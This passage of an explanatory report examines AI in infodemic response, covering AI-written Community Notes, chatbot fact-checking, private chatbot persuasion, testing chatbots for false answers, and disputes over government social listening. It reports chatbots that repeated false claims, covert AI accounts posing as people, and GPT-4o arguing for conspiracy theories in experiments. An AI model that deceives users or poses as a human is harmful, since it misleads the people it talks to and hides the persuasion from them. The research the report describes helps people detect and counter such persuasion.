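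ReliefWeb's *Responsible AI use can advance risk communication and infodemic management in emergencies* reports a similarly mixed view among 54 experts from 27 countries, convened by the University of Zurich and WHO's European office. They expected AI to help agencies follow public concerns in real time and adapt advice to different languages and communities, but warned of bias, loss of privacy and badly targeted messages that could harm vulnerable people. These are informed opinions and don't show how often the benefits or harms occur.

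The best field evidence on AI-written corrections comes from X, which has let approved AI programs propose Community Notes since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that these programs helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86 percent. X's own program wrote 52 percent of the notes published in June 2026. Miller and colleagues work for X, but an independent analysis also found that AI notes did well. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that X showed 18.0 percent of AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9 percent of human-written ones. Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral tone. Their most common complaint was that a note was unnecessary.

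Writing notes faster with AI did not get them judged much faster. R Street Institute found a median wait for a verdict of 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human-written ones. In a separate field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), AI-written notes took a median of 7.4 hours to be judged helpful, compared with 5.9 hours for human-written ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The wait is mostly for human raters. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to be published, and that 54 percent of the undecided notes had fewer.

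A health agency would have the same problem. Suppose the team in the model has 80 working hours a week and spends four on each narrative, three on research and drafting and one on scientific approval. If AI did all the research and drafting, the team could answer at most 80 narratives a week. Faced with 400 a week, it would cover 20 percent instead of 5, and it could cover more only if approval were quicker or lighter. Approval exists because a wrong official answer can damage trust in all the others.

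Chatbots that answer the public directly avoid this step. On X, people can reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true, and Grok usually answers within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) analysed 29,294 of the posts that people asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Only 3.3 percent had a visible note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with one.

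It is less clear how far readers can trust those answers. Wack and Warren cite a test in which an earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3 percent of the time, so the posts must have been hard to judge. In Wack and Warren's own data, 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives readers little to check.

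Tests of other chatbots have produced conflicting results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 percent of the time in January 2026. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories, but advised more caution with the AI summaries that some search engines put above their results. The models may have improved between tests, or NPR's questions may have been easier. An agency that plans to use a chatbot should test it on the rumours and languages of its own outbreak.

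Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false at users' request, it found 51.4 percent true. If those judgments are roughly right, people needed confirmation about as often as correction. X does not show notes that confirm an accurate post, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on these posts. Infodemic teams are better placed to answer such doubts because they start from questions as well as falsehoods. If a frightened family asks whether their type of Ebola really has no approved vaccine, the useful answer is yes, followed by what they can do.

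### When an answer spreads the claim

Correcting a claim that few people have heard can introduce it to people who hadn't. This risk is different from the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief of someone who already holds it. Linegar and colleagues note that recent research has questioned how often backfire happens. Even without backfire, a correction can spread a little-known claim if some new listeners remember the claim and forget or distrust the correction.

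In an invented example, a false claim about a vaccine has reached 1 percent of a town of 100,000 people, and three in ten of those who heard it believe it. A radio correction then reaches the whole town. Half of the 300 believers drop the claim, but one in 200 of the 99,000 people hearing it for the first time starts to believe it, which adds 495 believers. The town ends up with 345 more believers than before.

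If 20 percent had already heard the claim, the same broadcast would leave 2,600 fewer believers. On these assumptions, the correction does more good than harm once about 3 percent of the town has heard the claim. The threshold would be lower for a claim that was about to spread anyway, because people would otherwise first hear it without a correction.

The prebunking trial is only partly reassuring. Voters who read a refutation before the rumours believed them less. Those who read the rumours without a refutation came to believe them slightly more, which suggests that exposure alone does some harm. But fraud claims had been prominent in American politics for years, and many participants already agreed with the rumours, so the trial cannot show what happens when a health ministry denies something that nobody in the audience has heard.

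An organiser could use AI to post hundreds of strange claims in the hope that an official will publicly deny one and so repeat it to more people. A team can reduce this risk by explaining the subject without repeating the claim, for example by describing how nurses store and check the vaccine instead of denying a story about poisoned vials. A canvasser at the door, like the volunteers in Liberia, can also ask what the household has heard before deciding what to answer.

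### Persuasion without false claims

Much persuasion contains no false claims to correct, because a true story can mislead by what it leaves out. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. They estimated that unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines did far more to discourage vaccination than the stories fact-checkers had flagged as false. Many more people saw the unflagged stories. Some of these were accurate reports in mainstream newspapers about people who had died soon after vaccination.

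AI propaganda also relies on more than falsehood. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) studied its use in Taiwan and India. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade rather than deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal risk and protect their reputations. People defending Taiwan against propaganda saw deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain narratives look more common than they were. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) studied another real campaign and found that propaganda differed from the mainstream press in its vague language, thin sourcing and use of opinion in place of factual reporting.

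DC Weekly shows how software can do this at scale. Its AI-written articles often kept the facts, people and quotations of the news stories they came from, so a fact-checker could have found nothing false in many of them. Notes from the model, left in the articles by accident, show that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about the American government and NATO. The software also scored news stories by importance, apparently to help choose which to rewrite.

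Responders can supply the context that misleading messages leave out. R Street Institute found that AI writers described 80 percent of their notes on X as adding "missing important context", compared with 60 percent for human writers. For deaths after vaccination, the missing context is how many people would have died anyway. If one adult in a hundred dies in an ordinary year, about 385 in every million will die in any two weeks, vaccinated or not. A campaign could publish a true story about a different one of those deaths every hour for more than two weeks.

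The same explanation would answer all of those stories if the agency monitors deaths and can show that there were no more than usual. If there were more, health officials should treat the stories as a warning and investigate. Context also cannot answer a true complaint about the response itself, such as the unpaid wages of Congo's health workers.

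## What can responders do when persuasion is personal and private?

A team can supply missing context only if it knows what people have heard. One-to-one conversations with an AI chatbot are private, so listening software can't collect them. The chatbot also writes different words, and often different arguments, for each person, so fact-checkers have no single text to refute. When someone makes a false claim under a public post, a nurse can object and later readers see both comments, but nobody else is present in a chatbot conversation to do this.

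Another false rumour about James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, shows how much investigators depend on text they can compare. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) describes an analysis that found 605 copied or near-identical posts spreading the rumour on X. It found no independent proof that the accounts had coordinated, but the repetition gave people a reason to investigate. If a chatbot had told the rumour to 605 voters separately, changing the details each time, there would have been no matching posts to count.

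### Why secrecy may matter more than persuasion

Personal data added less than half a point to a chatbot's effect in the largest trials, so an organiser would gain little persuasive power by using it, but the gain in secrecy could be larger. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Chatbots arguing for the theory raised belief substantially but had little effect on the posts, while those arguing against it changed the posts a great deal.

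A team that read only public posts would therefore have missed most of the people the chatbots misled. The posts were an exercise, and some participants might have repeated the theory to their families later. But the result suggests that people can come to believe something without posting about it online.

A private channel hides a persuasion campaign from outsiders, and personalization also hides it from the recipients. Suppose a woman in Bunia hears from an online friend that the clinic sells blood, and her neighbour hears from a different online friend that the burial teams want her land. Even if they tell each other what they heard, neither has any reason to suspect a common source.

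This secrecy has drawbacks for the organiser. A private conversation cannot make a view look popular, as dozens of public posts can. The organiser also has to find every listener, which made up nearly all the cost of persuading people by chatbot in the American estimates. A private campaign would therefore probably be smaller than a public one. Nobody has documented a large private campaign so far, though outsiders would be unlikely to see one.

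### How outbreak teams hear private talk

Outbreak teams have always had to deal with rumours that pass between relatives and neighbours and leave no public trace. In Ituri, staff record the questions that listeners ask during radio programmes and combine them with rumours that volunteers and local leaders report, according to the WHO account that HIFA reproduces. The International Rescue Committee (2026) trained community leaders in 15 health areas of the province. Volunteers then collected concerns by going door to door and holding small discussions. Hotline logs and surveys include concerns from people the volunteers do not meet.

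As with the Red Cross notes, it does not matter whether a claim came from a cousin, a closed WhatsApp group or a chatbot, as long as somebody repeats it to a volunteer. People may also tell a neighbour things they would not post. Akenedli Gbadi Edith, a community leader in Bunia, told the International Rescue Committee that many residents denied the disease because the name Ebola frightened them.

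Volunteers learn what people believe but often not where the belief came from. They could ask "Where did you hear that?" and record the answer with the comment. This would identify some AI conversations, but someone who mistook a fake account for a friend would name the friend. Volunteers also miss households that refuse to open the door, and radio programmes miss people too wary to call.

### Surveys, tip lines and donated conversations

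Repeated surveys could detect changes in belief that people don't express in public, but only large ones. Suppose a campaign moves everyone it reaches by 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the stronger political chatbots did. A health agency surveys one random sample before the campaign and another afterwards, and the answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. The table shows how many people the agency would need in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

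| Share of the population reached | Change in the average answer | People needed in each survey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | about 560 |
| 10% | 1 point | about 14,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | about 1.4 million |

An agency that did detect a change would still not know the cause, since a clinic scandal could have the same effect.

Asking about the contact itself would be more efficient. In Liberia, Tsai and colleagues asked residents whether they remembered a canvasser's visit. A survey could similarly ask people whether a chatbot or a stranger online has recently discussed the vaccine with them at length. If a campaign had reached 10 percent of the population and everyone it reached remembered, about 100 of 1,000 respondents would say yes. The question should mention strangers because a covert AI account may pose as a person, as the accounts on Reddit did.

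Many people will say yes for reasons unrelated to a persuasion campaign. Surveys summarised in Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* find that 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. So an agency would need to ask the question before an emergency, then watch for a rise in yes answers. It would still miss a campaign that reached 1 percent of people, since ten extra yes answers in a thousand could be due to chance.

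People could send screenshots of suspicious conversations to a tip line, but those who most need help may be the least likely to do so. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants who talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and less adversarial than others rated a chatbot arguing against one. Their trust in AI also rose more. Users of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot, however, noticed its bias. Most reports would probably come from people the campaign had failed to persuade. These reports could still show responders what the campaign was arguing, but not how many others had heard it.

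Donated conversations would show what chatbots tell people who never complain. ChatGPT users can download their history and give it to researchers. Researchers can also collect conversations as they happen. WildChat, a dataset published in 2024, contains a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT.

Few donated conversations would be relevant. If donors discussed elections as often as Americans did with Claude before the midterms, 100,000 donated conversations would include about 500 about elections. If a campaign had influenced one in a hundred of those, researchers would have to find five conversations, each from a different person and each resembling an ordinary chat. Donation is also voluntary, and people who hide their views from the authorities are unlikely to take part.

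AI companies don't depend on volunteers, because they can see when one customer runs thousands of similar conversations on their systems. OpenAI's reports on Chinese, Russian and Iranian operations came from this kind of access. But companies cannot see what an organiser does with a model that anyone can download and run privately, and even a small model can persuade well with training. Companies also choose what to publish and when. A health ministry would need to know an operation's subject and country within days, but a company's report may appear months later. A company that secretly biased its own chatbot would also have no reason to report itself.

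### The false claim about James Talarico

Ordinary chatbots, not just hostile ones, can persuade people privately, because nobody else sees the answer when someone asks about a rumour. Some of their answers repeated the accusation in the Russia-linked video about Talarico.

The X account that posted the video used the name of one of Talarico's real former pupils. The next day, 21 October, the fact-checking site Lead Stories called the man. He said that he was not in the video, that nothing of the kind had happened, and that Talarico had been a great teacher. A detection tool rated the footage more than 99 percent likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories also searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no established outlet reporting the accusation.

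Chatbots had therefore found little reliable material on the subject. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked them whether anyone had accused Talarico of such an offence. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, though the pages it cited did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that both companies had announced in September safeguards for the midterm elections.

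Brandt attributes the failure to a "data void", which infodemic teams would recognise as an information void, though an organiser's invented claim created this one. The remedy is still to publish a clear, accurate answer quickly, where both people and chatbots can find it. Lead Stories and NewsGuard had each published one by the end of 21 October, but early voting had already begun.

Outsiders cannot estimate the harm. The video's view count is unreliable, since Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation into bots that inflated the view counts of fake posts about Democratic candidates. No one has published how many voters received the false answer from a chatbot, and neither Google nor Microsoft replied to NewsGuard's questions. Brandt adds that the Russian group may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

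### Testing what chatbots say

The Talarico answers were private, but anyone could use the chatbots that gave them, so NewsGuard could find the problem by typing in a question. Regular testing is therefore the closest equivalent to social listening for widely used chatbots, and political campaigns have begun to do it. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run For Something built after wondering what ChatGPT said about its roughly 400 endorsed candidates.

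The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the largest test before the midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. To imitate real voters, the researchers copied questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

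Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Anyone designing a test for a health ministry can avoid this dispute by asking questions the way the public does.

These errors could occur without anyone organising them, because voting rules change and the chatbots often gave outdated ones. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reports a similar everyday problem with Google's AI summaries, where one in nine claims lacked support in the cited sources. So a wrong answer is a reason to correct the record but very weak evidence of a campaign.

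Answer quality also varies by language. Gardner found that 32 percent of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. An agency that tested only in French could miss much worse answers in Swahili.

Two tests of foreign propaganda appear to conflict. For its October 2026 brief, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, the Global Disinformation Index commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a French model. The questions were about false or contested claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Each model repeated the claim about seven times in ten. When Mistral did so, it treated the claim as fact 48 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for Claude.

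But six chatbots did better than four search engines at spotting foreign propaganda in the August test by NPR and NewsGuard (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. News organisations had covered the shelling of the monastery, so accurate accounts existed. GDI's subjects included Russia's capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which had not happened, so no mainstream outlet had reported on it. Health rumours in the first days of an outbreak are more like the Volnoye claim, so a ministry should expect results closer to GDI's.

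GDI also found that a single test can mislead. It asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times and got four kinds of answer, ranging from a statement that there was no evidence of a capture to an unqualified claim that Russia held the village. If a chatbot gives a false answer one time in four, a tester who asks once will miss the problem 75 percent of the time, and one who asks eight times will miss it 10 percent of the time. If the chatbot does so one time in 20, a tester must ask 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

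An agency that tested 40 narratives in five languages on seven chatbots, 59 times each, would collect 82,600 answers per round. Software can ask the questions, but people would have to check at least a sample of the replies. A sensible agency would ask most questions a few times and ask 59 times only where a false answer could lead to a death.

It is less clear what to do about a bad answer. GDI tried blocking 191 sites linked to hostile states from Claude's searches. Those sites turned up in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar either way (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Blocking bad sources may achieve little if there are no good ones to replace them, which is another reason for health agencies to publish answers early.

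Testing chatbots misses anything that depends on the user. A tester normally starts a new conversation with a short question, but someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may ask leading questions and get a different reply. Testers also cannot question a chatbot that an organiser runs on private accounts and shows only to chosen targets.

### AI conversations that change false beliefs

Responders could also use personal conversations themselves. A 2024 trial by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, published in *Science*, supports the idea. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence against their particular version. Their belief dropped by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later.

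*Just the Facts* (2026) puts the effects in the 2024 research at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations and examines what caused them. The effect persisted when researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, when they halved the length of its replies, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It weakened substantially only when they forbade the model to use facts and arguments. This is good news for a small health team, because a hotline worker can send one well-researched reply without keeping up a conversation.

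The method needs facts, and new rumours often spread before the facts are known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) applied it to conspiracy theories about events still in progress, which is the situation an outbreak team faces.

The same technique can also spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief in a theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. Most started near the middle of the scale, and fact-checking software rated 91 percent of the theories false.

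| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The standard model tried to persuade people of the theory in 97 percent of conversations, so OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left the helpful effect roughly intact. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. These results should encourage AI companies to build in such limits, but an organiser who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

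After the conversation, a second chatbot reversed the damage by telling participants that the first had misled them and rebutting its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the version without safeguards, ending about 6 points below where it had started. One participant was 49 percent sure at the start that the government was using aircraft trails to control behaviour, 99 percent sure after the conversation, and 10 percent sure after the correction.

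Responders could hardly repeat this correction in practice. The researchers had a record of every false claim, knew whom the chatbot had misled and corrected them within minutes. A health team responding to a real private campaign would have none of these advantages, so finding the people affected may be harder than changing their minds.

### Vaccine chatbots and leaflets

Vaccine chatbots have done less well, partly because researchers compared them with other health information, not only with no information. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not, as far as they knew, had the HPV vaccine. For at least three minutes, parents either read official health information or talked with a GPT-4o chatbot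 that had been given their main reason for not vaccinating. A control group did neither.

Immediately afterwards, the official text raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations. A chatbot with GPT-4o's usual style raised it by 0.48, and one that wrote short, conversational replies raised it by 0.33. At 45 days, the official text still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had a detectable one. None of the three raised the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated.

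Parents assigned to the chatbots also dropped out more often. Of those 648 parents, 72 started the session but did not finish the questions, compared with 20 of the 649 in the other groups. The leaflet had an unrealistic advantage, since few parents outside a study spend three minutes reading one. The trial shows that official text can work as well as a chatbot once people pay attention, but not which would hold a parent's attention at home.

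The difference from the conspiracy trials makes sense if chatbots persuade mainly through facts. The main reasons to vaccinate against HPV are well known and fit on two pages, so a chatbot has little to add. Conspiracy theories vary, and few leaflets address the particular version a person believes. If this explanation is right, agencies should use leaflets and radio for common questions and save personal replies for unusual ones, though nobody has tested that approach directly.

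Chatbots may do more when they are part of a service. Sehgal and colleagues cite trials in China in which chatbots increased pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing. These simpler, partly scripted chatbots worked within a clinic's normal procedures. Information alone can also be worthwhile. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) gave Californian voters either a chatbot that used the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions about ballot measures and reduced their overconfidence, but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted.

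An official chatbot would also provide community feedback, a use these trials did not measure. People's questions would be informative in much the same way as calls to a radio programme, and some users would mention what another chatbot or an online friend had told them. The chatbot would miss people who distrust the ministry too much to ask it anything, and volunteers who visit homes are still a better way to hear from them.

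## Who may monitor public talk, and who will be believed?

People who distrust a health ministry may have good reason to avoid its chatbot, since a government that reads citizens' questions can learn who doubts it. An infodemic team needs the public to tolerate its monitoring and believe its answers. Both depend on who runs the team and what other powers that organisation has.

### Listening as surveillance

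In *Social Listening and its Issues*, Doan (2025) argues that the danger begins with how WHO defines social listening. Some WHO documents describe it as collecting and monitoring what people say, while others add a purpose, such as persuading hesitant parents to vaccinate. Doan concludes that WHO's version has three parts: listening, understanding, and "engaging and nudging". WHO traces the method to marketing, but a company pays for its own research and cannot send police after unhappy customers.

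Doan finds a closer parallel in Vietnam's *dân vận*, or mass mobilization, in which officials monitor, help and urge citizens to carry out the government's work. The government also uses listening software that it says can identify the public's moods and help "shape and 'manage' public opinion". It has worked with Facebook to remove or restrict posts it considers negative, including dissent. Doan does not accuse WHO of wanting this, but points out that WHO cannot control how governments use social listening. WHO's report on a 2021 conference listed possible abuses, including identifying citizens with "deviant" opinions.

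Doan describes several ways listening can lead to suppression. Officials may punish someone for a useful warning because part of it is wrong. In late 2019 the Chinese doctor Li Wenliang wrote to about 100 former classmates that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS, and police reprimanded him for it. The disease was COVID-19, so the message was inaccurate, but it was an early warning of the pandemic.

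Supporters of a policy may suppress doubts about it themselves. Early in 2020, Vietnamese officials wrongly announced that WHO and Britain's health department had approved a test kit from the company Việt Á. Crowds of commenters attacked people who questioned the claim and reported them to Facebook. Nobody formally punished the doubters, yet the wider public didn't learn the truth until nearly two years later, through a bribery case.

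An authority may also listen to its critics only to discredit them. When some Vietnamese people asked the government to relax its pandemic restrictions, national television replied, "Living with COVID-19 is the rhetoric of the rebels."

These cases show that the label "misinformation" can protect an official error. They don't show that a listening programme caused the attacks on the test kit's critics, because hostile crowds also form online without one. The cases come from one-party states, and Doan presents such abuses as possible, not inevitable.

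### The precautionary argument

The precautionary principle, which began in West German environmental law, holds that authorities should act against a serious threat without waiting for full scientific proof. An infodemic team could use it to justify listening before anyone knows which rumour will do harm. Doan agrees that the principle calls for preparation but argues that it should also govern the listening itself.

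Courts and treaties have attached conditions to the precautionary principle. An authority must assess the risk and may not act on a purely hypothetical one. If it acts under uncertainty, its measures must be temporary, and it must review them as it learns more. The benefits must outweigh the possible damage. The Wingspread Statement, a well-known version of the principle, also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public.

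Under these rules, a ministry that monitors talk about Ebola would have to name the danger it is looking for, set an end date, and show what the listening achieved before extending it. The last requirement would be hard to meet, since few programmes can show that they changed the course of an outbreak. Applied strictly, the rules might end most listening, and officials would then lose warnings like the one about Zika testing in Puerto Rico. A time limit with a review takes account of both the weak evidence for listening and the risk of stopping it.

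### Limits that answer part of the objection

Defenders of social listening can reply that it should be limited rather than abolished. A team can report themes and totals without names, publish its criteria for a harmful narrative in advance, and ensure that the people who analyse posts never ask a platform to delete them. Insecurity Insight showed similar restraint when it decided to leave political comments about Ebola largely unanswered.

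These limits would have helped in some of Doan's cases. A report that doctors in Wuhan feared a return of SARS would have been a useful alarm without exposing any doctor to the police. But the limits would have done little to protect critics of the Việt Á kit, because other citizens reported those critics. A rule requiring officials to recheck their own claims when many people dispute them would have been more useful.

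Reporting only totals does not always protect people either. If a weekly report mentions three complaints from one camp for displaced people, the camp's managers may guess who made them. Anyone may also be able to find the author of a quoted public comment by searching for its text. A team can reduce these risks by leaving out very small groups and paraphrasing comments, though its reports would lose some detail.

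Limits on monitoring conflict most with the search for organised campaigns. That search examines individual accounts, often including their login records, so a false positive means accusing a particular person, and these errors can affect some political communities more than others. A health team can therefore justify counting worries about a vaccine more easily than investigating who posted them. The team could pass its suspicions to separate investigators, who would need a court order to see private records and would have no role in the health response.

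### Why politics is harder than health

A health ministry can often support its claims with evidence that others can check. If a laboratory finds that a patient in Bunia has Ebola, a laboratory in another country can repeat the test. But much political persuasion is about what a government should do, or whether its leaders deserve to stay in office. No test can settle these questions, and the government has a stake in the answers.

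Even an accurate warning about foreign influence can help one side. Before the 2024 American election, intelligence officials warned the public about deepfake videos that spread false information about Vice President Kamala Harris, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US spy agencies. A supporter of Donald Trump could accept that the videos were fake and still notice that the warning came from the administration Harris served in.

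The problem continued after Trump took office. In a July 2026 address, he alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that Trump gave no evidence of miscounted ballots, and that the Chinese actions he cited involved legally acquiring voter rolls. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, led a new inquiry into the 2020 election and was present when the FBI raided an election office in Georgia in January 2026. She later testified that she was there to observe at the president's request. A voter who followed these events would have reason to wonder whether the next official warning was about China or about Trump's 2020 defeat.

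Health and politics overlap, though. The Vietnamese government had a stake in its test kits, and the US military spread false claims about a rival country's vaccine. Some political claims are also easy to check, such as when a polling station closes or whether the man in a video is who he is said to be. A government's answer deserves more trust when people outside that government can check it.

### The court dispute over contacts with platforms

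American officials were accused of censorship even for flagging false claims that could be checked. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the first Trump administration and Congress set up the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within the Department of Homeland Security. At the urging of Republican and Democratic election officials, CISA alerted platforms to posts that gave false information about voting, and the platforms could then remove them. Trump and his advisers later accused the agency of "censoring" conservatives, as CNN (2026) reports.

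In 2022 Louisiana and Missouri sued the federal government, alleging that officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19, elections and other subjects. A district court restricted officials' contacts with the companies, and an appeals court largely upheld the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it. According to the Free Speech Center's *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, because they had not shown an injury that the officials had caused and a court could remedy.

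In *Murthy v. Missouri*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that officials "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices". But she added, in a passage that Reason quotes, that the companies had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgment. The three dissenting justices saw "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". EPIC's *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) explained that officials were again free to tell platforms about misinformation campaigns that threatened public health or elections.

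The case ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA may not threaten platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and may not direct or veto their moderation decisions. Officials may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong. The Free Speech Center calls the ban permanent, but Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that it lasts ten years and covers only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states.

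The decree is weak evidence of what officials had done, although *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office, presents it as the end of a censorship campaign. The Supreme Court never decided whether the officials had broken the law, and the Justice Department that signed the decree answered to a president who had already condemned their conduct in an executive order.

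The decree's terms are more useful than its history because they distinguish answering speech from removing it, much as defenders of social listening propose. The Justice Department (2026) settled a related lawsuit in May, and Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said, "The proper antidote to speech one doesn't like, is more speech." An infodemic team that answers rumours and leaves the posts alone would meet that standard.

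### The closures of 2025

While the lawsuit was pending, the second Trump administration closed or reduced most of the federal bodies that tracked foreign campaigns. The table draws on CNN, The Record and OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026).

| Body | What it did | What happened in 2025 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Told platforms what foreign spies were doing on them | The attorney general dissolved it in February | To free resources and end "weaponization" |
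| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Exposed foreign propaganda | The department shut it in April | Congress had let its funding expire |
| ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center | Turned intelligence into public warnings | Gabbard scaled it back and moved its work to other offices | ODNI called it redundant |
| CISA's election teams | Passed intelligence to local election offices | The administration paused their work and reassigned staff or put them on leave | The administration accused CISA of censorship |
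| Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Shared security tools and threat information among election offices | It lost its federal funding | Budget cuts |

CISA lost about 1,000 employees in all, more than a third of its workforce. More than a dozen current and former officials told CNN that the administration could have shrunk the programmes instead of ending them abruptly, though some of these officials had helped run the work and so had reasons to defend it. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House intelligence committee, told CNN that the intelligence agencies would still be able to warn policymakers, but CNN found it unclear who would now warn the public.

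The free speech argument for the closures is strongest against CISA's alerts about Americans' posts, because a company might delete the posts in response. It is much weaker against the Foreign Malign Influence Center's public warnings, which were a form of "more speech". Even the FBI task force gave platforms information about foreign spies. The 2026 decree allows the agencies it covers to share information as long as they don't threaten anyone.

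### Weaker cooperation before the 2026 midterms

The closures made it harder to get warnings to local officials. CISA had run a monitoring room in every election cycle to collect and share information about threats, but the room did not open for the November 2025 elections, according to Axios' *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (2025). NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* (2026) reports that three state election officials said CISA no longer provided cybersecurity support specifically for elections.

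In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation among federal agencies, states and industry. Two days before the vote, CNN reported that federal channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026).

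Other evidence suggests that the federal government was still watching for foreign campaigns. CISA held a conference call with state officials 85 days before the election, though *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* (Landers) called it one of the agency's first broad outreach efforts of the cycle. In spring, *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections* (Lyngaas) reported that a joint election group of the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command was dormant, but The Record later reported that the two agencies expected to bring it back. In *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026), two leading Democrats on the intelligence committees said they had better access under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton.

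These accounts are compatible, because a senator can receive a good briefing while a county clerk hears nothing. Mark Warner, one of those two Democrats, had raised this problem earlier in the year, asking about any new intelligence, "where's the distribution model to get it out to the local election officials?"

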